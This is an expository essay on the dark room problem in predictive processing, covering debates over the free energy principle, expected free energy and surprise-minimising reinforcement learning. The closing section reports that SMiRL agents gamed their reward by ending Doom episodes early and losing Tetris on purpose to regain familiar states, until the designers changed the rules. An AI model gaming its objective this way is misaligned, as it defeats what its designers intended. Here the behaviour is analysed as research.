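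Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma for self-prediction. The claim that people predict how long they will linger in rooms may be false. If "prediction" is defined loosely enough to make it true, the same kind of explanation will fit any behaviour. One could then say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone also quote a published explanation that people seek company because the brain has a prior that "brains don't like to be alone".

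Thornton had made a similar criticism in 2012 by imagining four robots with cameras at a football stadium. Each minimises surprise but calculates probabilities differently, so they respond differently when a patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture. One robot considers pink rather unlikely in a stadium and crashes into a barrier while trying to see it more sharply. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third finds smooth patches of colour improbable and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football and social norms, realises there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

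All four robots follow the same principle, so the principle predicts almost nothing until somebody specifies how the robot assigns probabilities. The fourth also seems far more intelligent than the others, and the difference comes entirely from what it knows about the world.

Clark thought Thornton had exaggerated the freedom to choose probabilities, because robots that had to survive and reproduce would soon lose useless models. Friston added that for any environment, only one model has the lowest average free energy, and selection would favour it. Clark asked what determines the environment and the period to average over. Friston replied that the task is only to keep free energy low over time, and that whatever does this for longer exists for longer.

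This appeals to survival to rule out a starving agent in a dark room, which is reasonable, but it makes the principle look like a truism. Friston called the tautology "deliberate" and compared it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Klein objects in his notes that an organism can exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment can make it sterile without killing it, and natural selection needs organisms that reproduce. The free energy principle explains very little about reproduction.

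Friston also argued that the principle goes beyond the truism, because it implies that adaptive agents must do some kind of perceptual inference. Klein accepts that they must, but notes that hardly anyone disputes this. He thinks Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action requires causal contact with the outside world.

Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, reach a conclusion close to Sun and Firestone's. They describe predictive processing as a universal modelling tool with unrestricted degrees of freedom, and think it should count as a computational framework that may help researchers develop theories, not as a unifying theory.

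A theorist could answer the charge that predictive processing fits any result by stating what an animal expects before observing what it does. For example, an experimenter could raise one group of animals in dim, monotonous cages and another in bright, varied ones, then measure how soon each group leaves a dark room. If animals learn to expect light, the group from the dim cages should stay longer; if that expectation is innate and fixed, the groups should differ little. Either result would be informative if the theorist had committed to one of them in advance, but otherwise predictive processing can accommodate both.

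### Optimistic predictions

In *Controlled Optimism*, a 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argued that agents are biased towards predicting good outcomes and make these predictions come true by acting. During a famine, for example, the body still expects adequate glucose, and this expectation sends the animal out to look for food.

The account relies on precision, the model's confidence in a prediction or sensory signal, defined mathematically as the inverse of the variance. A precise prediction works like a goal because the agent changes the world to fit it, as the shivering animal does with its expectation of 37 °C. The agent treats an imprecise prediction as an ordinary belief and gives it up when the evidence goes against it.

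Predictions can switch between being goals and being beliefs. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz treats this as a goal at first. If she discovers she isn't very good at maths, she lowers the expectation, and it becomes a belief about herself.

They also use precision to explain the hunger strike. Some expectations about the body are innate and very precise, but other expectations can outrank them. In a hunger striker or a martyr, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about the body. This is better than a prediction about drinking with a long list of exceptions, because the expectation of food remains and another expectation outweighs it. But unless someone can measure precision independently of behaviour, the only evidence that the political commitment has higher precision is that the striker isn't eating.

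Van de Cruys and colleagues give two reasons why an agent would act rather than update its beliefs. Precise predictions about the position and movement of its own body are particularly suited to triggering movement. More generally, the agent's generative model also includes learned expectations about when to act and when to update its beliefs.

Van de Cruys and colleagues offer some evidence that confident predictions have bodily effects. In placebo treatments, people who expect pain relief show changed responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters alter how confident they are. This supports the claim that precision matters, but it is weaker support for the claim that predictions replace desires, because people in pain presumably also want relief. Van de Cruys and colleagues also mention that clinical depression seems to go with greater realism and less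 motivation. That would fit if motivation depends on optimistic prediction, though the association doesn't show which causes which.

They also argue that the charge of triviality applies to the traditional view. Its explanation of why people give to charity is that they want to act charitably, which isn't very informative either. Predictive processing can at least describe where goals come from. Repeating an action can make the expectation behind it more precise, as with habits, and children take on expectations from parents and peers.

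Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that the theory is highly testable. They say that once a researcher has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This would be a strong test, and it would deal with the problem raised by Thornton's robots, whose probabilities nobody had specified. But they don't carry out such a test in their letter, and it would be very hard to list all of a person's initial expectations without looking at what people do.

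### The Homeostatic Room and the night out

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer by adding to the room a drip that supplies exactly the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat that keeps the temperature perfect, and similar equipment for the other bodily functions. In this "Homeostatic Room", every expectation about the body comes true without effort. The room should be ideal for an agent that minimises surprise, but Sun and Firestone think it unlikely that anyone would stay.

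The optimism reply's appeal to precise expectations about glucose and temperature may explain why an animal leaves an ordinary dark room, but it can't explain why a person would leave this one. A defender of the reply has to add optimistic predictions about other things, such as seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone accept that an agent with these predictions would leave and might become a well-adjusted member of society.

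They then ask what makes a prediction optimistic. Roughly, an optimistic prediction is a belief that events will turn out as one wants. For many people that might be a feast with friends, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. These people differ in their desires, and predictive processing was supposed to do without desires. Defining a good outcome as one that evolution favours doesn't help, because the ascetic's hopes don't match what evolution favours.

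A defender could drop the word "optimistic" and appeal only to precision, so that a goal is any prediction the agent holds too firmly to give up. Sun and Firestone's pessimistic cases make this difficult. Suppose that before a night out you firmly predict that you will drink too much. You may ask friends to keep an eye on you, or take less cash. But if people act to fulfil their firm predictions, you should end up drinking more, and your friends, who now expect it too, should encourage you. Likewise, people who expect a stock-market crash don't usually try to cause one, and someone who thinks her favoured politician will lose doesn't go canvassing for the opponent.

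Predictive processing can explain the crash and the election more easily. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, whether a prediction acts as a goal depends on the person's confidence that their own actions can bring the outcome about, and a single person can do little to crash the market. Drinking too much is harder to explain, because the person can easily do it and is confident that they will. The prediction seems to have everything it needs to act as a goal, yet the person tries not to drink too much.

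Sun and Firestone anticipate two replies. The first is that people don't know what they really predict, but then they would have to be implausibly ignorant of their own minds. The second is that the real prediction is "I'll overdrink, or I'll take steps to prevent it", but then something has to determine which half comes true.

A model could easily represent the person on the night out with two sets of probabilities, one for what is likely to happen and another for what the person would prefer. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker and colleagues, argues that the literature has conflated two theories that differ in whether they separate the two. One explains motivation by optimistic priors. The other, more recent, uses preferences together with expected free energy, a score for future actions. "Humean" refers to the view that beliefs move people to act only in combination with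 desires. Preferences look much like desires, so the second theory handles pessimism better but gives up some of the promised simplicity.

Anil Seth and colleagues had replied differently to Sun and Firestone, arguing that leaving the room raises surprise now but makes better predictions possible later.

### An error signal and an elephant

*Predictive Processing*, Klein's (2020) unpublished letter responding to Sun and Firestone, shifts the argument from behaviour to mechanism. Klein thinks people overlook a drawback of passing only prediction errors up to the brain's higher levels. Doing so saves capacity, but it leaves the brain with no desires, drives or reward signals.

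His example is opening the front door and finding an elephant. The brain's higher-level model of the living room is now badly wrong, and the only information it gets is the error. There are roughly three possibilities:

- The error is a single yes or no. The brain then has to guess again and again, like a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another.
- The error lists the difference between the guess and the scene in every respect. It then contains as much information as a direct description of the elephant, so the brain could have sent that and saved itself the trouble of sending a guess.
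- The error is something in between, such as the overall distance between guess and scene. That takes less capacity than the full list, but many scenes lie at the same distance, so the brain again needs several rounds.

Extra rounds of error correction take time, which an agent may not have when a lion is approaching. Klein quotes Ashby himself, who wrote with Roger Conant in 1970 that control by error is a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They argued that it is better to act before an error arises.

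Klein grants that predictive models have had several local successes, including models of motor control and early vision, and explains that the trade-off sometimes favours sending errors. But he objects that matching people's behaviour, however exactly, doesn't show that a model has captured the mechanism behind it. So even if theorists found a set of predictions that got every agent out of every dark room, they would still have to show that brains could use them fast enough.

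### How much the theory is supposed to explain

Sims connects the dark room to a disagreement among supporters about how much predictive processing covers. He distinguishes four positions, and each has a different problem with the room:

- *It explains only some perception.* The room is no difficulty, because the theory doesn't explain action. But few philosophers defend this position, since much of the theory's appeal is that it covers perception and action together.
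- *It explains some perception and some action.* Other processes, such as learning by trial and error which actions bring reward, can get the agent out of the room. This denies that agents act only to minimise surprise, and it removes the objection at once. The cost is that there is no longer a single principle.
- *It explains everything the brain does.* The defender has to show that the room is surprising, and therefore needs innate expectations and an account of why evidence doesn't change them.
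- *It explains all living processes, including evolution.* Natural selection can then supply the expectations, since each generation counts as an update of the last. The cost is the risk of triviality.

Clark defends a version of the second position in which a higher-level model determines when to rely on reward learning and when to predict in more detail. Sims argues that this amounts to the view that everything the brain does is surprise minimisation, because the higher-level model also works by prediction.

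Sims raises a problem for the third position about where innate expectations are stored. An animal can learn from its surroundings that two solid objects can't be in the same place. But species that share the same surroundings seek out different things, so a cave animal's attraction to the dark must be inborn. If the brain stores this attraction like any other prediction, errors should revise it. If it is fixed in the body, for example in the metabolism, it will resist revision, but then how the metabolism takes part in the brain's calculations needs explaining.

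Sims thinks the fourth position can answer this, because it treats the body as making predictions too. One of his examples is a cyanobacterium, a microbe that photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Its internal clock has a period of about 24 hours. If the microbe photosynthesises when the clock is set for darkness, phosphate builds up and resets the clock. One can describe this as a prediction error that revises a prediction.

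The clock keeps its rhythm without light, so a cyanobacterium in a permanently dark room would go on "expecting" morning, at least for a while. Friston's reply depends on expectations of this sort, and the example makes it more believable that evolution could build them into an organism. But a biologist can describe the clock as chemistry without mentioning predictions, much as an engineer can describe a governor without saying that it wants anything.

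Explaining why an animal would leave the room isn't enough either, because animals do more than live where they expect to live. Sims quotes the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a wolf that suddenly had plenty of deer would eat only its usual amount, and whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so surprising. Sims suggests that she may have a deeper expectation of having enough food and other resources, which outweighs her expectation of poverty. That may be right, but it again lets the theorist wait to see what she does before deciding which expectation was deeper.

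Sims thinks that predictive processing can handle the dark room if the free energy principle supplies the expectations, though he admits that the principle may have little empirical content. Klein had suggested that it might be an idealisation like the frictionless plane, literally false of any real system but possibly useful for forming hypotheses. Sims is willing to accept this, since many laws of physics may be idealisations too. But a frictionless plane can't be used to predict how a particular sledge will stop, and an idealisation of this kind wouldn't show that a particular animal leaves a dark room because it is minimising surprise.

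### Boredom as a departure from a set point

Most people would say they left the dark room because they were bored. *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) treats boredom as part of a homeostatic system in which people try to keep their mental engagement within a range. In this account, boredom is one of the signals that they have left that range, as feeling cold might be for body temperature.

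People find monotonous tasks boring because there is nothing left to work out, and very complex ones boring because they can't make sense of the information and give up. Trudel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that either always won or always lost. Those who felt they had very high or very low control were the most bored. In another experiment, people doing a task like air traffic control were most bored when it was very easy or very hard. Trudel and colleagues acknowledge that these studies assess engagement only indirectly.

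If this account is right, people would leave the Homeostatic Room as well as the ordinary dark room, because a drip and a thermostat don't provide mental engagement. The account also fits the fact that people don't enjoy total chaos, which an unlimited appetite for novelty would not explain.

The implications for the original argument depend on how one describes engagement. If people regulate engagement for its own sake, then they don't act only to minimise surprise, and the brain has a drive of the kind that Klein thought predictive processing lacked. Trudel and colleagues place their account within predictive coding, where the set point is an expectation about the state one's mind should be in. On that description the dark room is surprising, but the theory must explain one more expectation. This expectation is easier to check than a prediction about rooms, because researchers can ask people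 how bored they are before seeing whether they leave.

Trudel and colleagues propose that people adjust their set point through experience, and that chronically bored people may have come to demand more engagement than their lives can provide. If the set point can rise, it can presumably also fall, so someone who spent long enough in a dull place might come to need less engagement. We would need evidence of how far it can fall to know whether boredom can keep people out of the dark room permanently or only for a time. In the short run, boredom seems to motivate people quite strongly, since Trudel and colleagues report evidence that bored people will choose to look at more unpleasant pictures.

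## Leaving the dark room to learn: the argument from long-run surprise

People may leave a dull room out of boredom without expecting to gain anything. Another reply to the dark room problem is that an agent has something to gain by leaving, because it can only keep surprise low over a long future if it learns how the world works, and it can't learn that in the dark. Seth, Millidge and colleagues made this argument in *Curious Inferences*, their 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone.

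Seth and colleagues start from the fact that an agent's actions change what it will sense later. An agent that knows little about its surroundings can't tell which actions will lead to the observations it expects, so it will keep being wrong. It should therefore accept some extra prediction error now to learn. Someone who has just moved to a city, for example, may get lost every day for a week while exploring the streets, but hardly ever after that. They conclude that, to minimise future surprise, "an agent needs to be a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present".

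The argument from long-run surprise needs a further premise, because an agent that can stay in the dark room forever will have little surprise in the long run too. Exploring reduces long-run surprise only if the agent will eventually have to leave, or if the room already conflicts with what it expects. Seth and colleagues can argue that the room does conflict, since they accept the optimism reply, which says that agents predict food, warmth and other good outcomes. Their argument therefore adds to that reply but can't replace it.

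### Expected free energy

Seth and colleagues rely on a quantity called expected free energy. It is a score for a plan of action, and lower scores are better. The score is the expected mismatch between the plan's outcomes and the agent's preferred outcomes, minus the information the agent expects to gain. In the notation used so far, the formula that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, analyse is

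G = E[−log p\*(s)] − E[KL(q(x|s) || q(x))]

Here E is an average over the observations s that the agent expects if it carries out the plan. The first term, the mismatch, has the same form as surprise, but it uses p\*(s), the probability of an observation under the agent's preferences, instead of a forecast. If an agent strongly prefers warmth, its p\* for warmth is close to 1, however cold the weather is likely to be.

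The second term is the information gain. The agent's beliefs about the hidden causes are q(x) before an observation and q(x|s) after it, and the divergence measures how far the observation moves them. Because the formula subtracts this term, a plan scores better the more the agent expects to learn from it.

For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps within its time horizon. It then chooses a plan at random, with better-scoring plans more likely to be chosen. If G is measured in bits, each plan's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of −G.

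### A mouse in a warm cellar

Suppose a mouse lives in a dark, warm cellar next to two gardens, one of which has food. The mouse thinks each garden is equally likely to have the food, and it has nothing else to learn. Its preferences concern only temperature, and they give warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1.

If the mouse stays in, it will certainly be warm. The mismatch is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the mouse learns nothing, so staying scores 0.15.

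If it goes out, it will see which garden has the food. This settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the information gain is 1 bit. But it may also get cold, and a cold moment has a mismatch of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. If the chance of cold is 27%, the expected mismatch is about 1 bit and the score is about 1 − 1 = 0. This is lower than the 0.15 for staying, so going out is better. If the chance is 58%, the expected mismatch is about 2 bits and the score is about 1, so staying is better.

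The first of these wins is narrow. Under the rule for choosing plans, a score of 0 against 0.15 means the mouse goes out 53% of the time, unless the designer adds something to make the rule favour the better plan more strongly.

The mouse's curiosity depends a lot on the preferences its designer gave it. If the preferred probability of warmth rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the chance of cold weather stays at 27%, the expected mismatch of going out rises to 1.8 bits and its score to 0.8, while staying in now scores 0.01. The mouse stays in, although it has just as much to learn as before. If it had no preference between warm and cold, both options would have the same mismatch, and it would favour going out as long as it had anything left to learn.

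The mouse's curiosity also fades. After one trip it knows where the food is, so a second trip would teach it nothing and going out scores 1 again. If the food moves from time to time, the mouse gradually becomes less sure where it is. The mouse will favour another trip once its confidence in the likelier location drops below about 72%, because the trip is then worth more than 0.85 bits of information. In a world that never changes, the information term won't bring this mouse out of its cellar again after the first trip.

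The mouse in this example doesn't care about food. If its preferences included being fed, knowing where the food is would also reduce its mismatch at later steps, and a plan to look first and then eat could score well on both counts. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) gives a simulation of this kind. The agent is in a T-shaped maze with 1,000 dollars in one arm, and a cue elsewhere reveals which arm. The agent checks the cue, then goes to the correct arm and gets the money. This shows that the method works on a simple problem, but it isn't evidence of curiosity for its own sake, because an agent that wanted only the money and had time for both moves would also check the cue.

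### Why static isn't interesting

A cruder kind of curious agent could look for whatever surprises it most. It would get stuck in front of a television that shows only static. If the screen has 100 dots, each black or white at random, every new frame gives the agent 100 bits of surprise, even after a year of watching.

Information gain avoids this. It is the average surprise of an observation minus the average surprise that would remain if the agent knew the hidden causes. For the static, both figures are 100 bits, since no hidden cause helps predict the next frame, and the gain is zero. For the mouse's view of the gardens, the figures are 1 bit and zero, so the gain is 1 bit. The mouse can therefore learn only from the gardens, even though the static is far more novel.

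An agent that doesn't yet know it is looking at noise has something to learn at first. Suppose a coin's bias could be anything from always tails to always heads, with every value equally likely. The first toss yields about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next toss yields only about 0.007 bits, although its outcome is still maximally unpredictable. The agent loses interest in the coin once it has found out that the coin is fair.

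The protection depends on how accurate the agent's model is, though, because the agent calculates the gain it *expects*. If it wrongly assumes that the static carries a secret code whose key keeps changing, it will go on expecting to learn something from each frame.

### Does the curiosity follow from free energy?

Many researchers have built artificial agents with a bonus for exploring. Proponents of active inference claim an advantage over this approach because their exploratory term is supposed to follow from the theory. Seth and colleagues write that such terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism", and contrast this with adding them ad hoc.

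Three of the four people who wrote that reply had already questioned whether this claim holds for the usual formula. Millidge and colleagues begin with the standard justification for expected free energy, which is that all of an organism's states, including those that determine its plans, change so as to minimise free energy. So the only consistent belief it can have about its own plans is that they will minimise free energy in the future, and since it doesn't yet know its future observations, it has to use an expected value. But more than one formula could count as the free energy of the future.

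Millidge and colleagues think the natural candidate should keep two properties of ordinary free energy. It should measure the divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its generative model, and it should never be lower than the surprise it stands in for. They construct a quantity that has both properties and call it the free energy of the future, or FEF. It differs from expected free energy in a single place:

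- the FEF is the average of log[q(x|s) / p\*(s, x)];
- expected free energy is the average of log[q(x) / p\*(s, x)].

In these formulas, p\*(s, x) is a version of the generative model biased by the agent's preferences. The FEF uses the beliefs the agent will have after the observation, while expected free energy uses those it had before. Subtracting expected free energy from the FEF leaves the average of log[q(x|s)/q(x)], which is the information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the FEF minus the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity term is there "by construction".

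Adding the information gain back to the mouse's score for each option gives an FEF of 0.15 bits for staying and 1 bit for going out, so a mouse that minimised the FEF would stay in the cellar. Millidge and colleagues say that the FEF actively discourages exploration, because it can be split into an accuracy term and a penalty for changing one's beliefs.

The two formulas also differ in how they relate to expected surprise, measured here using probabilities set by the agent's preferences. The FEF is never lower than expected surprise, whereas expected free energy is normally lower by the amount of the information gain. When the mouse goes out, its expected surprise is 1 bit, but its expected free energy is 0. It could lower its expected free energy further by learning more, without reducing its expected surprise at all.

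In their reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth and colleagues argue that learning is valuable because it will reduce surprise later. But in the formula, every bit of information improves the score by one bit, whether or not the agent will ever use it. If the mouse were going to die that evening, its score would improve just as much when it located the food. So the formula gives an agent a motive to leave the room, but the argument about long-run surprise doesn't establish that agents should follow the formula.

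Millidge and colleagues suggest a replacement, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). On their proposal, an agent should bring what it predicts will happen into line with what it wants to happen. It uses two generative models, one unbiased and one biased towards its preferences, and the FEEF is the divergence between them. The FEEF contains the same information-gain term as expected free energy. It also reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use one formula for perceiving and planning. Millidge and colleagues think one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires the FEEF, though they leave open which formula, if any, it requires.

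The FEEF handles the static badly, however, because besides the information gain it subtracts the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew the causes of what it sees. The two quantities add up to the total unpredictability of what the agent will see, so a bit of noise counts for as much as a bit of learning. Suppose an agent has no preference between black and white and can watch either a dot that is always black or a dot that flickers at random, and it already knows how both work. Lower scores are better. Under expected free energy, both dots score 1 bit, so the agent has no reason to choose the flickering one. Under the FEEF, the black dot scores 1 bit and the flickering dot scores 0, because the flicker matches the agent's even preferences. Millidge and colleagues present the extra term as a second drive to explore, but here it only attracts the agent to noise.

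Some theorists also try to justify the usual formula by deriving it from the steady state that a living system tends towards, using a quantity called a Gibbs free energy. Millidge and colleagues answer that they then have to justify the Gibbs free energy as an objective. They allow that the original version of the theory may contain a deeper justification, since it treats time as continuous, whereas their own analysis divides it into steps.

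Later work has made the ingredients more explicit without settling where curiosity comes from. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* starts with separate models for predictions and preferences and connects them through expected free energy. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that learns a model of its world, and tests giving it a preference for the changes that are most probable under that model. With this preference, the agent would stay wherever it expected the least surprise, which the paper recognises as the dark room problem. The paper's "easy solution" is a scaling parameter that can make the agent favour actions expected to improve its model instead. If a parameter can switch the agent from staying put to exploring, this agent's curiosity comes from a design decision.

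### Time spans, favourite songs and last journeys

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent might leave a dark room to make better predictions later. They object that Seth and colleagues never say how much later, and ask whether people minimise expected free energy over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. A theorist who can choose the time span after seeing the behaviour can explain almost any behaviour.

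In the mouse example, the best choice can depend on how far ahead the mouse plans. If we leave out the credit for information, going out produces 0.85 bits more mismatch than staying in. If what the mouse learns then reduces the mismatch by 0.05 bits a day, it makes up the difference after 17 days. The mouse should therefore stay in if it plans a week ahead, but go out if it plans a month ahead. The theory fits either choice, because we can say that a mouse that goes out plans at least 17 days ahead and that one that stays in doesn't. To test the theory, a researcher could estimate an animal's time span from one task and use it to predict the animal's behaviour in another.

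In their other objection, Sun and Firestone doubt that people who seek out an experience are always trying to improve their long-term predictions. People replay a favourite song or reread a poem they love, already knowing what they will experience. Someone with a terminal illness takes the exciting trip they had always put off.

The song and the trip cause different problems. The traveller is a counterexample to the argument about long-run surprise, because there is no long run in which the new knowledge could be useful. Expected free energy can account for the traveller, since it assigns value to information even if nobody will use it. But a defender who relies on it has to give up the claim that people explore *because* exploring lowers their future surprise.

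The song is harder to explain with the formula. Someone who knows every note gets almost no information gain from playing it again, so only the listener's preferences can explain the choice. The theorist can write in a p\* that gives the song a high probability, but such a preference looks much like a desire to hear it.

Sun and Firestone's first article mentioned rollercoasters and poetry, so Seth and colleagues had already considered examples of this sort. They conceded that their approach may not explain the details of either, and called such behaviour distinctive "though rare". Sun and Firestone think these are the wrong priorities, because art, adventure and helping strangers are a large part of what makes people's lives worth living. They have a point about the importance of these activities, and listening to music isn't rare. Still, a theory can explain why animals investigate unfamiliar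 places without explaining poetry, as long as its supporters don't claim that it explains everything about the mind.

The two sides also disagree about testability. Seth and colleagues regard the free energy principle as a framework, to be judged by the testable hypotheses it produces. They list models that predict eye movements, biases in an agent's beliefs, and the course of reward learning. One of these models simulates a bacterium-like agent that must find food. If the agent learns only while pursuing its goal, it can settle too early on a poor solution, and seeking information helps it build a more accurate and complete model. This supports the claim that exploring is useful to such an agent, but it provides little evidence about why people explore.

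Sun and Firestone reply that eye movements and bacterial swimming are important but aren't what the dispute is about. They also complain that neither group of defenders says what result should lower anyone's confidence in the theory. Seth and colleagues do say that experiments could distinguish between free-energy formulas by how agents behave when they escape from dark rooms. One such experiment could use the black dot and the flickering dot. Expected free energy predicts that people who have watched both long enough to know how they work will feel no pull towards the flicker, whereas the FEEF predicts some pull. The experimenter would have to measure people's preferences for black and white beforehand, since otherwise a taste for flickering could explain any result.

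### Agents that don't need an accurate model

Others have replied by questioning whether agents should try to predict the world accurately at all. In *Seeking Uncertainty*, a thesis at the University of Guelph, White treats the dark room as a problem about curiosity, which is widespread in animals and seems to conflict with a drive to resolve uncertainty. White's solution is an enactivist reading of predictive processing. Enactivists explain the mind through an organism's interactions with its surroundings, and give internal representations of those surroundings a much smaller role.

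Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, simulated an individual active inference agent. Based on this model, they argue that the paradox comes mainly from an old belief, typical of computational theories of cognition, that agents should have accurate models of the world.

*An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2017) illustrates the alternative with an earlier simulation of an agent that moves in response to light. The agent behaved adaptively using a simple model that bore little resemblance to its environment, whereas most active inference agents until then had a detailed one. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) explains that such "action-oriented" models can be rough linear approximations, or just links between sensing and moving.

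Suppose a robot's model contains only a fixed expected brightness of 10 and the rule that driving forward makes things brighter. The rule is inaccurate because it ignores distance, shadows and the position of the lamp. But in a dark room, where the reading is 0, the robot can't remove the error by changing its expectation, so it drives forward until the reading is 10. If the expected brightness could adjust to the evidence, it would fall to match the dark room and the robot would stay there, like the agent behind the locked door, even though its model would be more accurate.

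This supports Baltieri and Buckley up to a point. Pursuing accuracy leads an agent to hide only if accuracy is its sole aim, or if it also corrects its goals to fit the evidence. The mouse in the cellar has perfectly accurate beliefs about the weather but keeps its preferences separate from them, so its beliefs can improve without weakening its goals. The crude robot leaves the dark because its expected brightness is a fixed set point, which somebody chose to be 10. Once it finds a spot with that brightness, it has no further reason to move.

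Buckley co-wrote both this diagnosis and the reply to Sun and Firestone, though the two are in tension. The reply gets the agent out of the room by giving it a drive to seek information, whereas the simulation work suggests that it can manage with knowing very little. They are compatible if the agent is curious only about the few things in its model. A robot whose model contains only brightness and forward motion can't gain information about anything else, so whoever decides what goes into the model also decides how much the robot can be curious about.

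## Game-playing agents trained only to avoid surprise

In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) tried to do without curiosity or fixed expectations, such as the crude robot's brightness of 10. The agents' only reward was for being in states like the ones they had already been in. This reward does not solve the dark room problem by itself, because an agent's expectations adapt to wherever it is. Berseth and colleagues relied on the agent's surroundings instead, arguing that in the real world, weather, accidents and other agents cause so many surprises that keeping things predictable takes skill.

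These experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Much of the later work has been on finding a single method that also works in environments where nothing happens.

### How the reward works

An episode is one run of a game, and the agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, here a neural network. Training goes roughly like this:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent's history contains only the opening state.
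2. The policy receives the current state, the number of steps so far and a summary of p, a probability distribution fitted to the states in the history. It then picks an action.
3. The game moves to a new state s, and the agent's reward is log p(s), which is its surprise with the sign reversed.
4. The new state joins the history, and the program refits p.
5. After a batch of steps or episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more reward in total.

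In Tetris, p records how often each square of the board has been filled. If a square has been filled in 10 of the first 100 steps, a block there now adds −3.3 bits to the reward, while an empty square adds −0.15 bits. The model treats the squares as independent, so the reward for the board is the sum over its squares.

The policy needs p as an input because the same board can earn different rewards at different times, and without p the rewards would seem to change for no reason. Having p also lets the policy plan for changes in p. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, explains that the agent can earn reward by going to familiar states or by going to states that will shift p so that later states become familiar. He attributes the complex behaviour to the second way.

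### Building a shelter

Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of a robot that stands outside in changing weather and builds itself a house. Suppose the weather has eight equally likely states, so each step outdoors brings 3 bits of surprise, and nothing changes indoors, so each step there brings none. Building takes five steps, all outdoors, and the unfamiliar sight of half-built walls adds, say, another 2 bits to each.

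Whether the robot should build depends on the length of the episode. Over 20 steps, standing outside produces 60 bits of surprise. Building produces 25 bits and the remaining 15 steps add none, so the robot should build. Over eight steps, standing outside produces 24 bits and building still produces 25, so the robot should stay outside.

If the weather never changes, an agent standing outside experiences no surprise, however long the episode lasts. Building a house would add 10 bits of surprise when the agent saw the walls and would prevent none, so the same reward that led it to build in bad weather now favours doing nothing.

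Treating the steps indoors as having no surprise is a simplification, because p also has to adjust to the house. If p gives the indoor state a probability equal to the fraction of past steps spent there, then after five steps outdoors and five indoors that probability is 1/2 and the surprise is 1 bit. After 45 steps indoors, the surprise has fallen to 0.15 bits. A policy that considered only the next step would never enter the house.

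Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events make the agent's states more varied even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In a stable environment, the agent stays close to where it started unless it takes a coordinated series of actions. They considered most of the standard test environments of the time stable, and chose unstable ones for their experiments.

### Tetris, fireballs and cliffs

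The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, much smaller than usual, and each piece had three squares instead of four. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost. It did as well as a comparison agent that was penalised one point for each defeat. Berseth and colleagues suggest that their reward may be easier to learn from because it gives feedback at every step, whereas the comparison agent received none until it lost.

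The researchers also ran two agents with the opposite motive. One, ICM, earned reward when its predictions about the game were wrong. The other, RND, had to predict the output of a fixed random network that processed each observation. It earned reward for its errors, which are large for unfamiliar observations. Both agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell during training.

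In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies threw fireballs, and Berseth and colleagues counted how many hit the agent. The surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge, while the novelty-seeking agents got worse. The results for Tetris and Doom are averages over six training runs with different random seeds.

For the simulated humanoids they used 12 seeds and measured how often the figure fell:

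- At the cliff, the figure started out moving towards the edge at 1 metre per second. It learned to brace itself against the ground and stop there.
- On the treadmill, which moved backwards at the same speed, it learned to jump forwards.
- On a narrow pedestal, it learned to keep its balance while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it.

Surprise avoidance reduced falls in all three. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, so they fell in many different ways.

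These are good results for a reward with no terms for rows, fireballs or falling. But in each of these games, the outcome a player wants to avoid is also the disorderly one. A humanoid that falls off a cliff, for example, passes through many unusual postures, while one that stays up keeps a fairly steady posture. The experiments show that avoiding surprise can produce skill when failure is disorderly, but they don't show how often that is the case.

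### Losing on purpose, and other limits

An appendix to the paper describes how agents could avoid surprise by losing. In Doom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar opening scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to turn on the game's "god mode", a setting that normally makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could keep its surprise low by quickly stacking pieces into a single tower and losing. The researchers changed the rules so that the board emptied after a defeat but the episode and its history continued.

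Losing quickly was these agents' version of the dark room, so the designers added a rule to prevent it. Under this rule, defeat suddenly empties a full board, which is surprising, so the agent has a reason to keep playing. The Tetris player's apparent will to survive therefore depends partly on that rule.

Berseth and colleagues repeated the humanoid experiments with episodes of fixed length. The humanoids still fell less often at the cliff and on the pedestal, but the algorithm had difficulty learning on the treadmill.

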